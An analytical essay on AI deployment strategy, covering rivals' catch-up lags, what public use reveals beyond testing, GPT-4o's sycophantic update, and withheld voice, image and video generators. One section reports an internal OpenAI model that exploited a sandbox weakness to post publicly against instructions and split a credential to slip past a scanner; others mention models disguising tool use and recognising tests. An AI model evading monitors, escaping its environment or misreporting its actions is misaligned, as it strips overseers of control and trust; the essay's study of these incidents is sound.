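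Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November, its managers discussed releasing it with GPT-4, which came out the following March. If they had done that and GPT-4's release date had not changed, rivals would have seen proof of demand about 15 weeks later than they did. If OpenAI had withheld both, rivals would have had no such proof until another company launched a chatbot that people liked, and nobody knows how long that would have taken.

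Google reacted to ChatGPT's popularity, which hardly anybody at OpenAI had predicted. A chatbot that people did not like would not have had the same effect. Meta let Americans talk to BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, and no rival declared an emergency.

Investors put billions of dollars into AI between 2016 and 2022, as Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* recounts. After the launch, private investment in generative AI rose to $25.2 billion in 2023, roughly eight times the 2022 figure, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Total private investment in AI fell slightly that year, so investors were partly moving money from other kinds of AI. In September 2023 Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion.

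The investment that ChatGPT attracted may have sped up rivals more than anything they copied. Epoch AI concluded in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that computing power matters most in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company needs a year or more to turn a funding round into chips and then a new model, so the effect of ChatGPT on investment would appear in models from 2024 onward. By then GPT-4 and other launches had also attracted money, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects from ChatGPT's.

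The rush of early 2023 did not produce a model as good as GPT-4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that GPT-4 had led the institute's index of model ability for longer than any other model. Anthropic claimed to have beaten it only in March 2024, with Claude 3 Opus, a year after OpenAI launched GPT-4 and 19 months after OpenAI finished training it.

### How long rivals take to catch up

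Rivals have since become much quicker, as reasoning models show. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It had trained the model by trial and error. It hid most of o1's reasoning from users, partly to stop competitors from learning from it, but published charts showing that the model improved steadily with more of this training and more time to think. Just over four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the price, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI also estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's computing power to train, though its figure for o1 is little more than a guess.

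DeepSeek published GRPO, the training technique it later used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI had seen o1. DeepSeek could learn from o1 that spending heavily on such training was worthwhile, but it would have learned the same if OpenAI had published the charts and withheld the model. So o1 probably sped up DeepSeek, but the public launch may have added little to the effect of the announcement.

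DeepSeek's publication of R1's weights then led several other Chinese companies to publish the weights of their own models. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models when it released Ernie 4.5, and cited DeepSeek as one of its reasons. The launch spread a practice that companies cannot undo once they have published a model's weights, whereas discussions of acceleration risk usually focus on speed.

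Matching a model on tests is also easier than matching it in use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1. They say open-weight models weren't good enough for many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune until Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026.

Researchers have measured the lag in several ways:

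| Follower | Leader | Lag | Date of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic group | AlphaFold 2 | Seven months, for a near match | 2021 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | Four months | January 2025 |
| Best open-weight models | Best closed models, all abilities | Three months | October 2025 |
| Best open-weight models | Best closed models, all abilities | Four months | May 2026 |
| Best open-weight models | Best closed models, hacking skills | Four to seven months | August 2026 |
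| Best open-weight models | Best closed models, hacking skills | Six to seven months | October 2026 |

The August 2026 estimate comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the lag had earlier been six to ten months. The other figures for open-weight models come from Epoch AI, which bases its general estimates on its Capabilities Index, a single score combining many tests. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

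*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes two meanings of lag. One is the time since the leaders were at the follower's current level, and the other is the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' current level. Researchers usually report the first because the second is a forecast. If the leaders speed up, a follower that is four months behind by the first measure may need much longer than four months to reach today's frontier.

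The time a rival takes to catch up after a launch is uncertain, because companies release models in steps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. That put it ahead of GPT-5, which was eight months old and had scored 150.0, but behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old and had scored 153.5. The index is also imprecise. Epoch AI gives K2.6 a plausible range of 148 to 159, which overlaps the range for GPT-5.5, the leader's newest model that month.

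Company leaders have made claims about the size of their lead that soon looked doubtful. Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted this with Kimi K3, which came out ten weeks later and rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks did not test hacking, so the results did not prove Amodei wrong. AISI's estimate of four to seven months, published in August, suggests he was somewhat too confident.

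In an essay that gu-log (2026) summarises, Anthropic argued for protecting the American lead because, if American and Chinese companies are nearly level, both will release models faster and test them less, and governments will hesitate to regulate. The same reasoning applies to American companies racing one another. A wide lead would ease the pressure on the leader, but a company that launches early to keep its lead gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

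These lags don't prove that launches speed up rivals. Followers who copied every launch would trail by a few months, but so would followers who had started later and were improving at the same rate on their own. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to see whether followers slowed down during a period when the leaders kept their best models private.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, which came close to providing a test of whether a public launch speeds up rivals. But OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale the same month, so rivals could pay to study that model instead. AISI described both models as among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen since it began testing.

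### Whether withheld progress builds up

People who favour early release argue that if a company keeps training while it withholds models, it will eventually release something far beyond what the public has seen, and people will have to adjust to several advances at once. OpenAI uses a version of this argument to defend iterative deployment.

When a company releases a model it has withheld, the jump in what the public can use depends on what its rivals have released in the meantime. On Epoch AI's index, the best closed models improved by roughly one point a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Suppose a company with a four-point lead releases nothing for a year while its rivals release everything, and all of them improve by a point a month. At the end of the year, its private model is 12 points better than its last public one. But its rivals' public models have also gained 12 points, so the jump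 is only four points, the size of its lead. If every company withheld its models for the year, the jump would be 12 points.

In this example, rivals improve at the same speed whether or not the leader launches. If withholding slows them down, as its supporters hope, they will be further behind at the end of the year and the public will see a larger jump. Supporters therefore cannot claim that waiting both slows rivals and leaves the public with only small steps, though they can accept the larger jump if the company and governments spend the year on safety.

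The early months of 2023 are the best evidence that progress builds up when companies withhold models. GPT-4, Claude and LaMDA had all existed in some form for months or years, and products based on all three reached the public within about four months of ChatGPT's launch. That launch sped up rivals by prompting them to release what they had been holding back.

Claude Mythos Preview is weaker evidence than it first appears for the warning that withholding models leads to sudden leaps. Epoch AI found it about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, but Anthropic had not been withholding its earlier progress. It had released Claude Opus 4.6 that February, and it released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. The leap came from the model itself. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI did release to the public, was a similar leap.

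The last objection to withholding is that rivals respond to models they hear about, even if nobody can use them. Other groups copied GPT-2 while OpenAI held back the full version, and a rumour about Anthropic's unreleased chatbot reportedly hurried OpenAI into launching ChatGPT. These cases show that withholding a model avoids speeding up rivals only if the model is kept almost completely secret, and that announcing a model gives rivals a reason to build their own even if the company then withholds it.

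Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 by publishing a 244-page system card. DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, says Anthropic aimed to let defenders get ahead before less careful developers had equally capable models. AISI likewise treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders can use that time only if somebody tells them what is coming, and Anthropic could not warn them publicly without also telling its rivals.

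## What public use teaches that testing does not

A company that withholds a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, does not learn how the public would have used it. Staff who favour early release see this as a loss for safety. In their view, monitoring how people use a released model lets the company find and correct failures, then apply what it learned when it trains and tests the next model.

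This feedback loop works only while the company controls the model. Once the company has published the weights, it learns only what users choose to report, and its corrections reach only those who download the new version.

Testing before release misses failures because testers try far fewer things than the public does, and because they try different things.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one in 100,000 conversations. If testers hold n conversations typical of public use, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

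| Conversations | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 million | 10 | More than 99.99% |

Testers need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 100,000, and the same threefold rule of thumb works for other rates. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues noted that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a once-in-100,000 failure would occur 10,000 times daily.

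Staff also have to notice a failure. Suppose an automated grader reads a million conversations, ten of which contain the failure, and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless ones. Staff then have to find ten real failures among about 1,000 false alarms, and they may give up on that category of failure before they find one.

Testers can sometimes learn about rare failures without public use. Jones and his colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, put each query to a model many times and measured how often it gave a harmful answer. The riskiest queries in a small set followed a regular pattern, which the researchers used to estimate the risk of the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. But testers have to know which failure they are looking for,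 and the method assumes that their queries resemble those of real users.

Tests often look so unlike real use that models can tell the two apart. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real use. For every kind of traditional test, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with the public, and running more tests of the same kind won't correct for that.

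### What GPT-3's users did with it

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is the best early evidence for the loop of releasing a model and learning from its use. Miles Brundage and Jan Leike, who both later criticised the company, wrote it with six colleagues after OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 for nearly two years.

OpenAI's staff had mostly prepared for influence operations, in which governments or political groups secretly spread propaganda. They built their first systems for catching misuse around risks such as misleading political content. They later stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, many of them for other purposes, such as advertising dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies. The staff had not foreseen some of this misuse and had expected other kinds to be rarer.

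OpenAI limited the length of the text GPT-3 could produce because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. It then let a small number of customers generate longer texts in a pilot and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. The staff came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading content were the greater danger.

OpenAI applied some of these lessons to later models. It treated GPT-3 as an internal research project at first, and did not filter toxic text out of the training data as thoroughly as it might have. It later built programs to detect hate speech, violence and other forbidden content in the model's output, and used them to clean the training data for GPT-3's successors.

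OpenAI did not publish how many cases of each kind it found, so readers cannot tell whether propagandists were rare or careful enough to avoid detection. A spammer who sends thousands of similar requests is easy to notice, but a government agency can disguise its requests as ordinary copywriting. OpenAI's monitoring of forums during the GPT-2 release had the same weakness. The account is therefore good evidence that users do things the staff did not expect, but weaker evidence that the staff were wrong to worry about propaganda.

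### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The updated model encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* it endorsed harmful statements.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that ChatGPT users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control.

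| Check before launch | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but not sycophancy | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users | Did not stop the launch |
| Trial with a small share of users (A/B test) | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users liked the update |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | How the model felt to use | Some said it felt slightly off |

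Although the experts were uneasy about the update, OpenAI's managers went with the users' approval and launched it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, gives a harsher account. It reports that staff called the update HH and that people in the trial were more likely to come back to it every day, according to four employees. In The Decoder's summary, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told managers that HH was too sycophantic, and managers approved it anyway because engagement mattered more to them. OpenAI says that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

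In the Times's account, testers found the fault and managers overruled them, while in OpenAI's, testers noticed that something was wrong but could not identify it. In either case, OpenAI learned from public use mainly that it should have listened to its staff.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday its managers could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted, and that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI thus removed the update four days after everyone had received it, which is quick for a fault that four kinds of checks had let through. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update could have reached hundreds of millions of people. The Decoder reported that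 the restored version had its own problems with sycophancy.

OpenAI had received warnings before the update. The Times investigation, also published in The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), describes an influx of emails to Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders in March. The senders wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was helping them solve mysteries of the universe.

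The case complicates the safety-data argument because user feedback helped to cause the fault. OpenAI had trained the model on people's reactions to earlier models, and people tend to reward answers that agree with them. Such feedback can show a company what users like, but that may be bad for them.

Lessons from public use did feed back into OpenAI's testing. The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. Its research on users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT was not yet part of its launch process in May 2025, but by June 2026 its researchers included emotional reliance among the failures they tracked across models.

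### A long-running model inside OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI presented its pause of an internal model as further support for iterative deployment. The model, which had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture that spring, was trained to work alone for very long periods. When it met a security restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped.

In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions told entrants to post to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the closed environment where it was running, then posted its method on GitHub. In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. When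 a scanner blocked it for using a login credential, it split the credential in two and rejoined the pieces later, where the scanner would not detect it.

Staff paused access and turned these incidents into new tests. They found that the model was forgetting instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them. Because each action can look harmless alone, they also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions and can stop the work until a person has looked at it. When they replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be minor, including a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

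OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". But no one outside the company had used the model, so the case supports monitored use by a small group, with the option to stop at any time. It is also evidence against releasing such a model straight to the public, who would have encountered the same failures without the monitoring. The GitHub incident happened during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, which measured the model's ability rather than its safety. Longer and more realistic safety tests might have revealed the same persistence.

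### Where the loop breaks

When a company learns about a model's faults from public use, its users bear the harm. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public", which he said no other industry would be allowed to do. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), by the OpenAI researcher Sheahan, gives some small examples. ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet program in response to an ambiguous request, and the program deleted all of the user's data. It kept telling another user, who had felt a strong earthquake, that there was no evidence of a recent one in the area. Testers would have struggled to foresee either case, and the first fault became apparent only when the user ran the program and lost the data.

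People in a trial can at least agree to take the risk. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference, so people who asked ChatGPT for advice that weekend did not know they were using an updated model.

The loop also fails if the company does not see the harm. Sheahan's method uses AI models to find conversations in which the user becomes more upset, then judge whether ChatGPT was at fault. Conversations in which the user became more upset were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's rules for its models. The method should work well for deleted data and badly for flattery, because flattery may make the user happier as the conversation goes on. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and concluded that the company "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening",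 as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

Lessons from one model may not apply to the next. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan in 2025 that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future models would differ so little. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports his doubt, because the company had designed its tests for models that stopped working on a task sooner. OpenAI's 2025 statement of its safety philosophy also called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems".

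Finally, the company cannot always undo what a model has done, even after correcting the model. OpenAI quickly withdrew the method that its model had posted on GitHub, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had thus learned from a rival's unreleased model.

That leak did OpenAI little harm, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, applied the same objection to the worst case. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argued that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should not build it until they know how to avoid that, since nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. Supporters of early release can reply that smaller mistakes with weaker models will teach developers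 how to avoid the fatal one, but Trager's doubt about whether the lessons carry over applies here too. OpenAI accepted part of the objection in its 2025 statement, saying that some future models may be too risky for general release and that it might then limit them to trusted users or release only tools that the models had developed.

### Whether a small group would teach as much

A company could run the same loop with fewer users. Suppose again that a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, that staff recognise one occurrence in 20 through monitoring, and that they then need two days to correct the fault, roughly as long as OpenAI took with GPT-4o. On average, 20 failures will occur before staff recognise one, however many people use the model. With fewer users, those 20 failures take longer to occur, and fewer others occur during the correction.

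| Conversations a day | Average time until staff recognise the failure | Failures before then | Failures during the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 days | 20 | Fewer than 1 |
| 1 million | 2 days | 20 | 20 |
| 100 million | Half an hour | 20 | 2,000 |

With a trial of a million conversations a day, the company learns within two days what it would learn from a full release, and causes about 2 per cent of the harm. With 10,000 conversations a day, this takes more than six months, long enough for a rival to catch up. By this arithmetic, a company should widen access until it finds failures quickly, then keep it at that level for a while. Only much rarer failures require a full release to find, and the company may prefer not to wait for those to harm the public.

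The calculation assumes that the small group behaves like everyone else. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small group, who liked it. The problem was what OpenAI measured, so a larger trial measuring the same things would have given the same wrong answer with more confidence. Volunteers may also differ from the public. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI planned an optional "alpha" phase for people who want to give feedback before a launch, but few of those volunteers are likely to be criminals or people who rely on ChatGPT in a crisis.

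Conversations shared by volunteers can still help predict how often newer models will misbehave in public use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. They had newer models rewrite the last answer in about 100,000 of these conversations. The rates of bad behaviour in the new answers were on average within about a factor of three of the real rates, although the conversations were two to three years old. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure connected with models that carry out tasks, such as lying about tool use, than for the other kinds. The volunteers had mostly been chatting, so their conversations gave the models few chances to fail in those ways.

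OpenAI does the same with its own users' recent conversations, which lets it try out a new model before anyone uses it. Williams and his colleagues analysed about 1.3 million such conversations. When the frequency of a kind of bad behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a launch, the method had predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. The researchers could compare the method with OpenAI's usual tests only on forbidden content, such as sexual material. On that content, the method was right 92 per cent of the time. The usual tests, built from past requests that had made models misbehave, were right 54 per cent of the time, little better than guessing.

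The method is less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that the new model would fail as often as the old one. It also greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2 after launch, 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real service, which they think they can fix. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also acknowledges that the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so the company still needs testers who deliberately look for rare disasters.

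A company can learn much of what it needs to know about a new model by replaying conversations people had with the last one, which weakens the case for releasing the new model in order to learn about it. But the method depends on somebody having released the last one. Williams and his colleagues found that recent conversations gave better predictions than older ones from WildChat, and warned that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. A company that kept several generations of models to itself would have to test the latest on conversations from people who had never used anything like it.

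## Voice, image and video generators held back over misuse

A company learns most from public use when the people harmed by a model are the ones using it. A customer will complain if a chatbot deletes her data. But a man who clones his neighbour's voice has no reason to complain, and the neighbour may never have heard of the company. Developers of voice, image and video generators often learn of such harm from the news, so staff who want to solve the problem before launch have a stronger case than they do with chatbots.

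### Why one fake is enough

Most misuse of generated text depends on volume, which makes it easier to notice. A scam can succeed with a single phone call to a grandparent in a cloned voice, and the request to generate the audio looks like any other to anyone monitoring the service.

The forger also needs no expertise, because a voice cloner produces the finished fake from a short recording and a script. GPT-4 shortened the weapons experts' research, but anyone acting on its advice would still have had to obtain materials and work with them.

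Releasing a chatbot through a website is fairly reversible, but a company that shuts down an image generator cannot recall the pictures people have already saved and shared.

Sony AI's *Not My Voice* identifies five patterns in incidents with speech generators: cloning voice actors, defrauding consumers, "swatting" (false emergency calls that send armed police to someone's home), recreating the dead, and faking politicians. Most of them involve a particular person who did not agree to the use of their voice. Developers of these generators therefore have a clearer test for misuse than chatbot makers do, because asking whether the owner of a voice or face has consented is easier than defining a harmful essay. Delaying a release gives them time to build a way to check for consent.

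### Imagen, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

In May 2022 Google described Imagen, which generated pictures from text, but released neither the code nor a public demonstration. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, explained that people could use such systems for harassment and misinformation. They had also trained Imagen partly on LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In their small tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when depicting professions.

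Imagen was also worse at drawing people than other things. Raters asked which of two pictures looked more real chose Imagen's over the original photograph 39.5 per cent of the time, or 43.9 per cent when the researchers left out pictures of people. A perfect imitation would score 50 per cent. Fixing this fault would have removed one reason for withholding Imagen but strengthened another, because the model would have become more useful for impersonation.

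OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in stages after announcing it on 6 April 2022. It first admitted a few hundred people, many of them its own staff, and then up to 1,000 a week from a waiting list. It removed violent and sexual images from the training data, asked early users not to share realistic faces, and later blocked uploads of photographs that contained them. Wired reported in May 2022 that several of the outside experts who tested the model had suggested launching it without the ability to generate faces at all.

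OpenAI published a rare measurement of misuse from this period. Users had made more than 3 million images and flagged 0.05 per cent of those downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of the flags, or 150 violations per million downloaded or shared images. By late September users were making 2 million images a day, which would mean about 300 violations daily at the same rate if they downloaded or shared them all. The true number was probably higher, because people who make abusive images do not flag them.

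Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) describes it as one of the first text-to-image models widely available outside the research community. People could run it on a home computer with a good graphics card and switch off its safety filter. On 19 September OpenAI let DALL-E 2's users upload and edit faces, and on 28 September it removed the waiting list.

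OpenAI attributed these changes to better filters and what it had learned from early users. The filters had improved, but the rush of the last five weeks also looks like a response to competition. Midjourney, another image generator, had opened to the public in July, so people on OpenAI's waiting list could already use a similar tool.

Google waited much longer. After some smaller trials, it put a successor to Imagen into its free chatbot, Gemini, on 1 February 2024. Three weeks later it stopped Gemini from drawing people because the model had produced images such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google admitted that it had tuned the model to show a range of people without allowing for requests where that made no sense. Saharia and his colleagues had identified the original bias 21 months earlier, but the delay did not ensure that Google's fix worked.

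Google's researchers turned out to be right about the training data. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a larger successor to the collection that had worried the Google researchers. Stable Diffusion's developers had trained it on images from LAION-5B.

Four Imagen researchers, including Saharia and William Chan, later founded Ideogram, which released its own image generator in August 2023. The decision to withhold Imagen may not have been among their reasons for leaving, but they took their know-how with them, as some of GPT-3's makers did when they left for Anthropic.

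### GPT-4o's image generator

OpenAI showed images made by GPT-4o when it announced the model in May 2024, but did not release the feature until 25 March 2025. It had attributed the delay in GPT-4o's multimedia features to safety work, but never fully explained why image generation took ten months. Google released a similar feature in an experimental version of Gemini two weeks before OpenAI did.

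When OpenAI released ChatGPT's new image generator, it loosened its rules on public figures. The previous generator, DALL-E 3, refused requests for public figures by name, but the new one could depict adult public figures unless they opted out. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, defended the change in a public post. She wrote that the company was moving from blanket refusals towards preventing real harm, and that employees of AI laboratories should not decide what other people may create. OpenAI still blocked sexual deepfakes, set stricter rules for uploaded photographs of people, and attached data to each file recording its origin.

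Brad Lightcap said that 130 million people made more than 700 million images in the first week. If they had broken the rules as often as DALL-E 2's early users, that would mean about 105,000 confirmed violations. The rules had changed by then, so this is only a rough indication of scale. Even when almost everyone uses a feature innocently, its users can make more abusive images in a week than a small company's reviewers could examine.

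### Cloned voices

On 16 June 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, which could imitate a voice from a two-second recording. The Independent quotes Meta as saying it would not publish the model or code "because of the potential risks of misuse", and notes that Meta pointed to no specific harm. Microsoft had already withheld its own voice cloner, VALL-E, for a similar reason (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

Microsoft also withheld VALL-E's successor a year later. *VALL-E 2* (2024) claimed that the system matched human speech for the first time. Microsoft called it "purely a research project" and had no plans to put it in a product or open it to the public. The researchers warned that people might use such a system to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification. They wanted any practical version to include a way to confirm the speaker's approval and a detector for synthetic speech.

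The claim that VALL-E 2 reached human parity rests on a small test. Twenty native speakers of American English rated samples from 40 speakers, on a scale of 1 to 5, for how closely they resembled a recording of the same person. VALL-E 2 scored 4.61 and genuine recordings scored 4.13, probably because people sound slightly different each time they speak, while the model copies the recording it is given. In a harder test with many accents, VALL-E 2 matched genuine speech when given three seconds of recording to copy, but with ten seconds it scored 4.26 and genuine speech scored 4.74.

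A model this good at matching a short voice sample is useful to a forger, even if it sounds less like the real person over a longer stretch. Microsoft withheld the model but published how it was built. The researchers had used public audiobook recordings, existing open-source tools and 16 graphics processors of a type that Nvidia introduced in 2017. They also reported that 10,000 hours of speech worked almost as well as 50,000. A well-equipped university laboratory could attempt a copy, so withholding the model mainly kept it from people who wanted a finished tool, and they could already buy one.

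In January 2023, the start-up ElevenLabs opened a voice-cloning service to the public. Within days, users of the message board 4chan were posting cloned celebrity voices reading racist and violent texts, and ElevenLabs limited cloning to paying customers. By contrast, OpenAI had found no one misusing GPT-2 during its staged release.

In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake President Biden discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The man who made the recording told NBC News that it had taken less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. He had used ElevenLabs, according to the security company Pindrop.

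### Voice Engine

OpenAI built its own voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, in late 2022. From a 15-second recording, it could read a text aloud in the speaker's voice. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes a staged release. OpenAI demonstrated the model to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023, used it for ChatGPT's spoken replies that September, and let developers use six preset voices in November. It had recorded professional actors for all of these voices, so customers got natural speech but could not copy anyone's voice.

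OpenAI then prepared to sell access to the cloning feature itself. It planned to open it to 100 developers on 7 March 2024, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025). It intended to choose developers whose apps had a social benefit or used the technology responsibly, and had already set prices. OpenAI postponed the launch and on 29 March presented Voice Engine as a preview, with no way to sign up. The company had applied to trademark the name just over a week earlier (Fortune, 2024).

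OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) said that the risks of voice cloning were "especially top of mind in an election year". A few partners were already using the voice-cloning model, including doctors in Rhode Island who had restored a young brain tumour patient's voice from the soundtrack of a school video. Partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and could not let their customers clone voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored its use. Before any broad release, it wanted a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go" list to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

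The sudden change from a priced product to a cautious preview suggests that somebody at OpenAI objected in March 2024, but no account of an objection has become public. BGR guessed that the company wanted to avoid controversy before the election. That would explain the timing of the change, but not why OpenAI kept the feature restricted after the election.

A commentator for GZERO Media doubted that the trial was needed to understand the risks, since criminals were already using cloned voices to convince parents that their children were in trouble. The trial could still teach OpenAI something about safeguards.

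Preset voices also caused trouble. In May 2024 the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, sounded eerily like hers, after she had declined to lend OpenAI her voice. OpenAI said that Sky's voice belonged to a different actress and withdrew it.

OpenAI announced "broader access" to cloned voices in *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025), but only for customers it judged eligible. That restriction was still in place in October 2026. OpenAI now requires a customer to supply two recordings of the same person, one to copy and one in which the person reads a set sentence consenting to the copying. The service rejects the request if the voices do not match or the speaker departs from the script. All API customers can, however, create a new voice from a written description, and OpenAI tells them not to describe a named person.

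The consent recording is the check OpenAI asked for in 2024. It stops a forger who has only a clip from somebody's social media account. A more determined forger could try to produce the consent sentence with a rival's cloning tool, so the check depends on OpenAI's ability to recognise synthetic speech.

### Sora, from preview to closure

OpenAI previewed Sora, which made videos of up to a minute from a written description, on 15 February 2024 and gave access to outside testers and a group of artists and filmmakers. In March, Mira Murati told the Wall Street Journal that Sora would come out within the year, but that OpenAI would not release anything unless it was confident about how it might affect elections. In October, Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, said in an online question session that the release was delayed because OpenAI still had to improve the model, deal with impersonation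 and other safety problems, and find enough computing power.

Safety concerns and a shortage of computing power are hard to separate as reasons for withholding a video generator. A company short of chips gains nothing by releasing one early, so it can cite safety without giving anything up. Computing power was a real limit for Sora, since the version OpenAI finally released was faster and cheaper.

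On 26 November 2024, some of the artists testing Sora put a working link to it online and complained that OpenAI was using them as unpaid testers and publicity. OpenAI suspended their access within hours. It released Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 9 December, a month after the American election. The company blocked sexual deepfakes, let few users upload pictures of people, and labelled the videos as AI-generated.

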